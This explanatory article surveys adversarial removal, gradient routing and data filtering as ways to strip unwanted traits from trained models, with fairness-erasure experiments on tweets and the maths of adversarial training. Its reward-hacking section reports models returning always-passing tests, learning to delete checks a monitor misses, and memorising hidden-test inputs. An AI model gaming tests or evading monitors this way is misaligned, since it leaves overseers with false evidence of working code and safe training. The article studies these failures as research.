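# Adversarial removal and absorption as ways to suppress unwanted behaviours in trained models

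## What does it mean to suppress a behaviour by removal or by absorption?

Adversarial removal and absorption are two ways to train a neural network that lacks an unwanted trait. The trait may be a habit such as deceiving users, a body of dangerous knowledge, or a fact about people that the network picks up from text, such as an author's race. In adversarial removal, the developer trains the network against a detector of the trait until the detector fails or reports nothing. In absorption, the developer lets the network learn the trait but makes that learning collect in one component, or under one condition, which the developer removes before release. Absorption is named for the effect it relies on, in which a component that already carries a trait takes up further learning of it, so the rest of the network learns less of the trait.

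### How a network learns and what it holds

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, known as weights or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Nobody sets them by hand. A training program feeds the network an example, scores the output with a formula called the loss (a high loss means a bad output), and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. This list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

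new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The cycle repeats over a vast number of examples.

A developer can change this rule in several places. Adversarial removal changes the loss to penalize the network when a detector succeeds. The classic version, gradient reversal, flips the sign of the detector's gradient before it reaches the network. Data filtering changes the training examples. Gradient routing, a form of absorption, changes which weights are updated by masking the gradient from chosen data in all but chosen parameters. Ordinary training has no such mask, so the gradient reaches every weight that could have reduced the error, and the developer doesn't control where in the network a skill is learned.

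Every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which are the network's internal representation of the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a network that processes images, where early layers might detect edges and deeper layers combine them into patterns such as faces. Researchers test whether a representation holds some property by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, gives the linear form of a probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property can be read from the activations.

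Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts without being shown the right output, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and a gradient step makes high-reward attempts more likely. For code, a program can do the scoring by running the tests and giving a reward if they pass.

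### One cheating model, two developers

When training is scored automatically, a model can earn reward without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a small case in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model receives some integers and a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 26, and has to write an expression that uses each integer once and equals the target (3 × 7 + 5). The prompt also contains a test function, and the model must return both its solution and the test. It gets full reward whenever the returned solution passes the returned test, so the easiest way to earn reward is to return a test that passes everything.

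Coding agents on larger jobs do similar things. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 systems-programming tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile shortfall on the hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues count the whole shortfall as reward hacking, which is too broad, since an agent that honestly builds parts that do not work together fails the same hidden tests. Their clearest case, a "compiler" that consisted of a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

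In the number game, a developer might have a monitor, meaning any rule, classifier or model that flags unwanted behaviour during training, that catches trivial tests but misses every other trick. The first developer subtracts reward from each flagged attempt. Ward and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the trivial tests disappeared. The model instead learned to remove the check that each integer appears only once, and did so in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Someone who relied only on the monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. Unless the monitor catches every trick, training drifts towards the ones it misses, because the penalty lowers the reward only for those it flags.

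The second developer does not change the reward. She adds spare neurons to the network, lets flagged attempts update only those neurons, and deletes them when training ends, a step known as ablation. Cheating still earns its full reward, so hiding it from the monitor earns nothing extra. In the same game, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the deletion. Cheats the monitor misses still update the parameters that stay, so the method works only if such cheats are rare in training or have little effect on those parameters. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which a penalty was known to backfire, and they did not measure how often that happens in practice.

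The idea of confining a behaviour in this way comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In a talk of the same name for the research organisation FAR.AI, a supervisor of that work said, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." The supervisor argued that penalising a capability can leave it in place and only give the model an incentive not to show it.

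### Information, dispositions and capabilities

So far, "trait" has covered three kinds of target. One is information, such as the race of a social-media post's author, which a classifier may be able to predict from the model's representation of the post. Another is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way, such as cheating on tests or deceiving users. The third is a capability, something the model can do when a person deliberately tries to elicit it, such as answering expert questions in virology. Developers need a separate test for each, because passing one is little evidence about the others.

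A representation can hold information that later layers never use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered correct answers from hidden layers even when the model's own output was wrong. So a trait that a probe can read may not show up in behaviour. When a probe fails to find a trait, the trait may be absent or the probe may be too simple to detect it. More powerful probes may infer features that the network itself does not use, as Belinkov (2021) explains in his review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers get better evidence about causes when they erase what the probe found and check whether the output changes, but even an unchanged output proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues therefore list evaluating alignment or safety among the inappropriate uses of probing results. For fairness, however,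 readability itself may be the problem, because anyone who later receives the activations can train their own classifier on them.

A model that has stopped doing something may still be able to do it. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of programming work, after removing every transcript in which a judge model had found cheating. On 99 new tasks, the fine-tuned model cheated on fewer than roughly 5% under ordinary instructions. When the prompt told it to subvert the task, it cheated on about 30%, similar to the rate before fine-tuning. These rates are rough because each method had only one training run, but they are consistent with the filtered transcripts determining the model's default behaviour without removing its ability to cheat.

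A model's lack of knowledge does not determine how it behaves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the text they used to pre-train models. The models knew little about the subject but answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and found that their models, after safety training, sometimes withstood attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails on propensities, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge. This conjecture rests on comparisons between different models and datasets, since none of their experiments varied only the target of the filtering.

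A model can also know little about a field and still recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, kept medical text out of pre-training and then taught their models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned this better than unfiltered ones. To refuse medical questions, a model has to distinguish them from other questions, so its representations presumably still contain information about whether a question is medical, even though the model lacks most medical knowledge.

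### Three yardsticks and two costs

The first criterion is training stability, meaning whether the same recipe produces a usable model from different random starting points and under small changes of settings. Adversarial removal is at a disadvantage when its detector (the adversary) learns during training, because the model's target changes as the detector improves. Absorption has no adversary, though Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing is sensitive to the choice of data, network region and mask strength. Any comparison also needs an untreated run, because training can collapse without intervention, as it did in two of Ward and colleagues' three untreated runs in the number game.

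Leakage, the second measure, means something different for each approach. After adversarial removal, researchers train an attacker, a new classifier that played no part in the original training, and measure how much more accurate it is than guessing. If the authors in a dataset are split evenly between two groups, guessing is right 50% of the time, so an attacker that is right 64% of the time gives an attribute leakage of 14 points. Routing leakage is the share of unlabelled unwanted data that the parameters left after ablation have in effect learned. If 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of virology are left unlabelled, and the model after ablation does as well on virology as an ordinary model trained on 2 million such tokens, its routing leakage is 2%. Because the two figures measure different things, comparing them can't show which method works better.

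The third measure is resistance to relearning, which is how much further training on the unwanted material it takes to restore a capability. It helps distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that performs badly when asked. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. They concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be scarcer than computing power. They note that the makers of the dataset and tests they used reported spending over $200,000 on them.

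Every method also reduces wanted performance to some degree. To measure this, researchers divide the data into a forget set, whose effect they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should keep performing well, and plot performance on one against the other. The more entangled the two sets are, the more performance the model loses on the retain set. Much of what someone needs to know to make biological weapons, for example, is ordinary biology. With absorption, useful skills can also settle in the spare parameters and be lost when those are removed. Ward and colleagues often saw worse performance on the intended task with absorption than with a plain penalty.

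The remaining difficulty is labelling, because detectors, masks and filters all depend on a person or program to mark examples as unwanted. Two measures of label quality are recall, the share of unwanted items that are flagged, and precision, the share of flagged items that are unwanted. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite a classifier for hazardous biology with 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

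### Data filtering, the method to beat

The simplest way to keep a trait out of a model is to never train on examples of it. The developer runs a classifier over the data and removes what it flags before training. The training procedure does not change, so filtering adds no instability and leaves no module to delete afterwards. Cloud and colleagues treat a model retrained without the forget set as the gold standard for removal. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already do some basic filtering.

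Filtering training data can take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues first searched each document for terms from a blocklist and sent only those with at least two hits to a classifier. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, which used less than 1% as much computation as training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Rathi and Radford blocked learning on individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document, because a harmless document can contain a few unwanted lines. GPT-2, an early language model, had learned basic French from fragments quoted in English pages. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the strongest version of this method reduced medical performance to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents reduced it to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about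 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

Researchers disagree about how well filtering works when labels are inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues argue that accurate labels are too expensive at the scale of pre-training, that benign documents can contain unwanted passages, and that larger models may learn dangerous things from the few examples a filter misses. A developer can then either accept the misses or discard useful data. Rathi and Radford agree that poor labels weaken a filter, but found that a low-quality classifier still worked well if they set it to flag more data and trained with enough compute. The case for absorption depends largely on this dispute. If labels cover only part of the unwanted data, a filter lets the rest train the whole network, while a component that already carries the trait might absorb some of it.

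In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, which makes a filter's misses more serious. Ward and colleagues discarded flagged attempts in six small environments where the monitor could detect some forms of cheating but not others. The forms it could not detect kept earning reward and made up almost all of the remaining cheating, as they did under a penalty.

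## How does adversarial removal work, and why is it hard to train?

Filtering works only when a developer can discard the unwanted examples. It can't remove a protected attribute such as age, because every tweet's author has an age. The developer instead needs a representation of each tweet from which nobody can work out the attribute, and adversarial removal trains for that directly.

The method grew out of work on adapting classifiers to new kinds of data. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a classifier trained on labelled synthetic images to work on unlabelled photographs. They trained it until a second classifier could no longer predict from its internal features whether an image was synthetic or real. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had the second classifier predict a person's gender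 or race instead. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, extended the approach to attributes with many values.

### Three networks and a reversed sign

An encoder turns the input x into a representation h. A task classifier predicts the wanted label from h, for example whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the adversary predicts the attribute s from the same h. Both classifiers have a cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. The objective combines the two losses:

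min over encoder and task classifier, max over adversary: L_task − λ L_adv

The adversary's training steps raise this quantity by predicting the attribute better, which lowers L_adv. The encoder's steps lower it by reducing L_task and increasing L_adv. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the task loss can rise in exchange for a given rise in the adversary's loss. Edwards and Storkey point out that without the task loss, the encoder would have a trivial solution, which is to map every input to the same h.

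In one training step, the encoder computes h for a batch of tweets, both classifiers make their predictions, and the program computes the two losses. It then works backwards through the networks to find the slopes. Between the adversary and the encoder sits a gradient reversal layer. On the way forward this layer passes h through unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary and the task classifier each take an ordinary gradient step on their own loss. With step size η, the encoder's update is:

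encoder weight ← weight − η × (slope of L_task − λ × slope of L_adv)

Suppose that for one encoder weight the slope of the task loss is 0.5 and the slope of the adversary's loss is −0.2, so raising the weight would hurt the task and help the adversary. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the weight falls by 0.07. If the encoder were trained to help both classifiers, as in ordinary two-task training, the weight would fall by only 0.03.

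The layer takes a few lines of code and works with standard optimisers, which explains much of its popularity. In Ganin and Lempitsky's experiments, it raised a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits blended into colour photographs from 57% to 81%, using labels only for plain digits.

Choosing λ is harder. An untrained adversary's gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 by the formula 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Developers still choose the final value by trial and error. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which applies gradient reversal to the language model RoBERTa, tests five weights between 0 and 1. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic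 Attributes from Text Data*, found that values above 5 made training extremely unstable.

How much accuracy a model loses at a given λ depends on the data. Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases, assuming networks of unlimited capacity. In the first, the attribute to be removed is unrelated to the prediction target. For example, the lighting in a photograph is unrelated to who the person is, so an encoder can discard it and recognise faces at least as well as before. In the second, the attribute helps to predict the target, as gender may help to predict savings because the data reflect existing inequality. The two terms of the objective then conflict, and λ determines how much accuracy the model loses.

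### What the adversary's loss measures

Take an attribute with two equally common values, and let p₁(h) and p₀(h) be the distributions of representations in the two groups. If the adversary outputs a(h) as the probability that s = 1, its expected loss is

L_adv = −½ ∫ [p₁(h) ln a(h) + p₀(h) ln(1 − a(h))] dh

At every h, the bracket is largest when a(h) = p₁(h) / (p₁(h) + p₀(h)). This is simply the true share of group 1 among inputs with that representation. Now write m for the average of the two distributions, (p₁ + p₀)/2, so that the best output is p₁/2m. Each logarithm splits into a term such as ln(p₁/m) and a constant −ln 2, and the loss of the best adversary becomes

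L* = ln 2 − ½ KL(p₁ ‖ m) − ½ KL(p₀ ‖ m) = ln 2 − JSD(p₁, p₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, is the mean of the two KL terms. It is 0 when the groups have identical representations and ln 2 when their representations never overlap. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) derived this result for networks that generate images while a discriminator tries to tell the generated images from real ones. Its formula, −ln 4 + 2 JSD, is the one above multiplied by −2.

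If the best possible adversary's loss, L*, is ln 2 (about 0.693), the two groups look the same and no attacker can beat guessing. Any weaker adversary has a higher loss than L*, so ln 2 − L_adv is only a lower bound on the divergence, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains for the image-generating case. An encoder step can therefore raise L_adv either by bringing the groups closer together or by moving the representations to where the current adversary is wrong, and both count equally in the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that training converges assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, which they say takes too much computation in practice.

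The adversary's loss can be misleading. Suppose h is a single yes-or-no feature that is on for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The best adversary is right 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.50. An adversary that has learned nothing assigns each group a 50% probability every time, so its loss is 0.693. Perfect removal would give the same loss, but here the feature still reveals the group.

Next, suppose the encoder flips the feature, so that it is on for 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. An adversary still using the old rule is now right only 20% of the time, and its loss jumps to 1.33. Reversing its answers would give 80% accuracy, even though the training chart looks better than it would under perfect removal. This is why Elazar and Goldberg count accuracy below 50% as just as informative as accuracy above it.

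*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) changes the encoder's target, training it to make the adversary give every value of the attribute equal probability. Making the adversary confidently wrong therefore doesn't help the encoder. This deals with flipping but not with lag, since an untrained adversary can also give uniform answers. On the Adult census dataset, the adversary's accuracy was 62%, against 65% to 68% for earlier methods, though the earlier figures come from other papers. In a common version of this dataset, the larger group makes up 67.5% of people. If the paper used that version, always guessing the larger group would be more accurate than this adversary, so a better attacker might recover more information about the attribute.

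### Why training goes round in circles

Flips like this one happen readily when both networks learn by gradient steps. Let the attribute s be +1 or −1 and let the encoder produce h = x·s, where x is a single weight. The adversary multiplies h by its own weight y and turns the result into a probability. Its loss works out as ln(1 + e^(−xy)), which is close to ln 2 − xy/2 when x and y are small. Apart from constants, this is the game

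min over x, max over y: xy

The solution is x = y = 0, where the representation carries no trace of the attribute. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this game to explain the oscillations of adversarial training. If both sides step at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 0, so the attribute is fully encoded and the adversary can't yet predict it. The adversary's weight y grows, which pushes x down. When x reaches zero, y is still large, so x keeps falling and the encoder now represents the attribute with the opposite sign. The adversary then has to reverse what it learned, and the cycle repeats in the other direction.

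Each lap also ends further out than it began. Squaring and adding the two updates makes the cross terms cancel, leaving

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At η = 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance. At η = 0.01, one lap takes about 628 steps and adds 3%.

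Other update rules behave differently in the same game. Gidel and colleagues analyse alternating steps, in which the adversary responds to the encoder's new weight, and extrapolation. Extrapolation takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient from the original point. The improved Euler method, a standard way of solving differential equations, averages the gradients at the original and trial points.

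| Update rule | Distance after 100 steps (start = 1, η = 0.1) | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 1 |
| Alternating | stays between 0.97 and 1.03 | 1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 | 2 |
| Improved Euler | 1.001 | 2 |

Updating the encoder and adversary in turn stops them from spiralling away from the solution, but they keep circling it. Most people still train image generators with alternating updates, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). Gradient reversal normally updates all the networks at once. Xie and colleagues chose gradient reversal based on an earlier report that it was easier to optimise because the encoder and adversary stay in sync.

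Real training is less hopeless than the toy game, because the task loss and other terms can pull the weights towards a solution. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, worked out when that pull is strong enough. Near a solution, the dynamics have a pull of strength |a| and a rotation of strength b. When rotation dominates, gradient descent with a reversal layer is stable only if

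η < 2|a| / (b² − a²)

In the paper's worked example, the pull is 3 and the rotation is about 99, so the step size must stay below roughly 0.0006 (the paper prints 0.0062, which does not follow from its own formula). In its experiments on digit images, the Adam optimiser diverged at step sizes above 0.001. Practitioners had noticed the problem before there was a theory to explain it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and reports that it quickly diverges with the wrong settings. The circling occurs only when the detector is learning, so a fixed monitor that lowers the reward in reinforcement learning does not cause it, though it may have other problems.

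### Attempts to stabilise the game

Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with the improved Euler method, which allowed larger steps. When they added it to a leading method for moving from synthetic to real images, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%. Training took 10,500 steps instead of 29,500, and each step took less than twice as long. Extrapolation, which works best in the toy game, could not train at step sizes above 0.006 and did worse than plain gradient descent. All these results measure accuracy on images from the new domain, so they don't show whether an attacker would find less of the attribute.

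*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) shows that ordinary simultaneous descent and ascent fails on every game of the xy type, including versions with many variables, and proposes fixing this by occasionally taking steps in the reverse direction. Deep encoders are far more complicated than these games, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over.

A more direct response to lag is to train the adversary more. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator steps for each generator step, though they used only one in their own experiments to save computation. But if the adversary becomes so strong that it gives the right group a probability of 99.9%, the slope of its loss with respect to its raw output is only 0.001, and the encoder receives almost no signal. Edwards and Storkey note that the signal is uninformative if the adversary is too weak.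 They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below 60%, but this helped only sometimes. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a loss with swapped labels that gives stronger gradients early on, but saw no significant improvement.

An adversary can be very confident only while the groups barely overlap, which is mostly early in training. Extra adversary steps are therefore probably most useful later, when the remaining differences are subtle. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains the classifier and adversary separately before adversarial training begins, then adapts λ during it. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, drop simultaneous training. To remove knowledge from language models, they train a classifier to convergence on the model's representations of instructions,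 freeze it, and train the model's middle layers to lower the probability the classifier assigns to the unwanted subject. Then they retrain the classifier and repeat. Each round starts with an adversary close to its best, but this requires training the classifier to convergence every time, and it still goes out of date within the round.

Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary from random weights every few epochs (passes through the data), which might keep it from relying on an old rule. They also tried giving the adversary a head start. Neither method improved on using larger, more heavily weighted or more numerous adversaries. However, adding adversaries made the main task harder to learn. With five, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for five epochs before it began to rise, and with ten the model could not learn the main task at all.

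Several adversaries may also end up learning the same thing. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) added a penalty that pushes the adversaries' internal features to be orthogonal, so that they pick up on different aspects of the representation. The paper compared three diverse adversaries with three ordinary ones over ten runs, using sentiment classifiers trained on tweets in two varieties of English. The diverse adversaries made predictions fairer and training steadier. The gap between the two varieties in the true positive rate (the share of positive tweets classified correctly) fell from 12.0 to 8.4 points, and its standard deviation across runs fell from 3.5 to 1.8.

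The hidden representation hardly changed. A simple classifier could still predict the author's group from it with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without any adversary. Han and colleagues partly attribute this to their set-up, which trained only two layers on top of a large, fixed pre-trained encoder. Even so, the result suggests that stable training or fairer output is not reliable evidence that the information has gone.

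Because the adversary used in training will be imperfect, some recent work adds a separate check. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) trains a new adversary on each candidate representation and uses it in a statistical test of fairness. For a yes-or-no attribute, the best adversary for this test is the one whose predictions have the largest covariance with the attribute. Training can also fail to find this adversary, though the encoder no longer changes during the search.

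### Penalties that need no adversary

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, avoid the game altogether. They penalise the mutual information I(h, s), a measure of how much h reveals about s, which for a balanced binary attribute equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence derived above. An adversary gives a lower bound on this quantity. Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound:

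I(h, s) ≤ E[KL(q(h|x) ‖ q(h))] − E[ln p(x|h, s)] − H(x|s)

Here q(h|x) is the encoder, which adds random noise to its output, and q(h) is the overall distribution of representations. The first term penalises all the information h carries about the input. The second is the error of a decoder that tries to reconstruct x from h and s. Because the decoder already receives the attribute s, storing it in h increases the first term without reducing the second, so training removes it from h. The last term is a constant that depends only on the dataset. All the networks now minimise the same loss, which removes the opposing objectives that can make adversarial training cycle.

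Errors are also safer with this method, because a poor decoder makes leakage look larger than it is, while a poor adversary makes it look smaller. The bound still can't certify how much information leaks, because converting the penalty into an amount of leakage requires H(x|s), which is generally unknown. The method also needs a decoder that can reconstruct the input, which is easy for a row of census data and much harder for a long document.

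Moyer and colleagues tested the penalty on the Adult dataset with attackers trained afterwards to predict the attribute. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.5% accuracy. The attacker beat that baseline by about 10 points against their method (77.6%) and by about 21 points against their reimplementation of Xie and colleagues' adversarial method (88.8%). Accuracy on the main task was similar, at 84.2% and 83.1%. On a second dataset, with only 1,000 people, the methods' results were too close to tell apart.

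Xie and colleagues reported almost no leakage from their method, but they tested it with logistic regression, a simpler classifier than Moyer's three-layer network. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low figure. In their runs, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted the attribute badly while a fresh one predicted it easily, as expected when an adversary falls behind the encoder. They acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker, and that an adversary trained to its optimum could do as well as their penalty. With an older penalty that uses no adversary and instead matches statistical averages of the two groups' representations, the attacker still reached 88.2% accuracy.

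## Can attributes removed by an adversary still be recovered?

Attributes removed by an adversary can often be recovered. On the census data described above, a new attacker predicted the attribute far better than the adversary trained alongside the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg looked for the same gap in text, and later papers on erasure usually cite their result to support the claim that adversarial removal does not fully remove attributes.

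### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. The race labels in the first, DIAL, came from an earlier model that inferred them from each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg kept labels with more than 80% confidence and treated African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. The second, PAN16, covers 436 Twitter users. Annotators worked out each user's gender and age group from LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs.

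The main tasks have no obvious link to who is writing. In the sentiment task, the model predicts whether a tweet contained happy or sad emojis, which the researchers had deleted. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet addressed another user, whose name they had also deleted. Each training set had about 160,000 tweets and each test set had 10,000. The researchers balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

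The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, here a list of 300 numbers. The adversary was a small network with one hidden layer, connected through gradient reversal. Elazar and Goldberg gave the attacker the same architecture as the adversary and trained it on the same tweets. They call this the worst case for an attacker, because it has to work with representations that the adversary had already helped to clean of the attribute.

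| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Main-task accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case, so a developer who watched only the adversary would have concluded that the attribute was gone. Chance can't explain the attacker's advantage, because the standard error of a 50% score on 10,000 test tweets is only about half a point. Adversarial training still reduced the leakage for race in the sentiment task from 14.5 points to 6.0, but for gender only from 10.1 to 8.5.

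Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder did not fully hide race even in the tweets it was trained on. They trained an attacker on 90% of those tweets and tested it on the rest, where it predicted race with 62.2% accuracy in the sentiment task. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

Rare words may be part of the cause. The researchers trained ten attackers and selected the tweets for which at least nine correctly predicted the writer's race. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and training updates a rare word's vector only a few times. Most of the leakage came from the LSTM, though. The attacker was right 67.8% of the time when the researchers combined a leaky encoder's LSTM with a cleaned encoder's word vectors, and 59.3% of the time when they combined a cleaned LSTM with leaky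 word vectors.

Strengthening the adversary reduced leakage only in some cases. For race in the sentiment task, hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units did no better than the original 300, and raising λ to 3 increased the leakage from 6.0 points to 10.2. At λ = 5 the model failed to learn sentiment at all. Using five adversaries at once worked best for both race and gender, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% and 54.1% respectively. For age the best setting was λ = 5 (53.2%), but accuracy on the mention task was 3.5 points lower than with the ordinary adversary. Each of these three attacker accuracies is the lowest from about a dozen settings, so leakage would probably be somewhat higher in a repeat.

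### Does the attacker work on other people's tweets?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned part of this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asking what kind of pattern the attacker was using. Some phrases, such as "as a mother", indicate an author's gender in almost any text, but other links between words and attributes hold only in one sample. For example, the word "bling" might go with one age range in reviews of accessories and with another in reviews of films.

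A replication of the 2018 mention task used the original code and the PAN16 data, with gender and age as the attributes to remove. The attacker was tested on 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, it predicted age with 53.5% accuracy and gender with 53.7%, both still significantly above chance, though lower than in 2018.

The attacker mostly failed on other data. It predicted gender with 52.6% accuracy on tweets by 100 other authors, which did not differ significantly from guessing, and with 50.7% on another set of labelled tweets. Nearly all its scores for gender and age on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media were within two points of 50%, except for age on blogs, at 55.1%. An attacker trained on an encoder that had no adversarial training transferred just as badly. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the 2018 attackers relied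 on correlations specific to one sample, and that these would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

The two papers conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Barrett and colleagues never tested race or the sentiment task, where the original evidence was strongest and included 166,000 unseen tweets. They describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main claim, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. Their findings undermine the evidence that the mention model had encoded gender and age in any general way. The race result has a different weakness, which is that the labels come partly from the words in the tweets. An attacker that predicts race is therefore largely recognising dialect, and neither paper tested whether it would succeed outside the DIAL corpus.

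Sample-specific leakage matters when someone publishes a dataset of representations, because an attacker who knows the gender of some people in it can train on their representations and predict the gender of the rest. A company worried about biased decisions on future applicants can ignore this leakage, since the correlation vanishes in new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image representations that hospitals might share, and assumes the first kind of threat.

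Newer work supports the finding on race. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested five earlier removal methods, one of them adversarial, on both DIAL tasks. They used versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model far larger than the LSTM, fine-tuned for the main task. Even with the best of the five methods, race could still be predicted 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 in the sentiment task.

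### Erasing an attribute with a formula

An adversary leaves information behind partly because it lags behind an encoder that keeps changing. A developer can avoid that by freezing the encoder and editing its output. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear classifier with weights w to predict the attribute from the representation h. The classifier's decision depends only on w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, so the method subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

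h ← h − (w·h / w·w) w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then w·h is 10 and w·w is 25. Subtracting 10/25 = 0.4 times w from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), and its dot product with w is zero. The same edit is applied to every input, so the classifier gives them all the same score and can no longer detect the attribute. A new classifier may still find the attribute along another direction, so the method trains one on the edited data, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

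Each round removes one more dimension when the attribute has two values. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe word vectors and 300 to remove it from BERT's representations, which have 768 dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, matched the result of the 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

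Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one projection can be enough. They prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean representation. This holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as cross-entropy.

Suppose first that the groups have the same mean representation. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's mean. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that score. Since the means are identical, that score is the same for every group, so the classifier's loss is no lower than if it ignored the representations and gave every input the same score.

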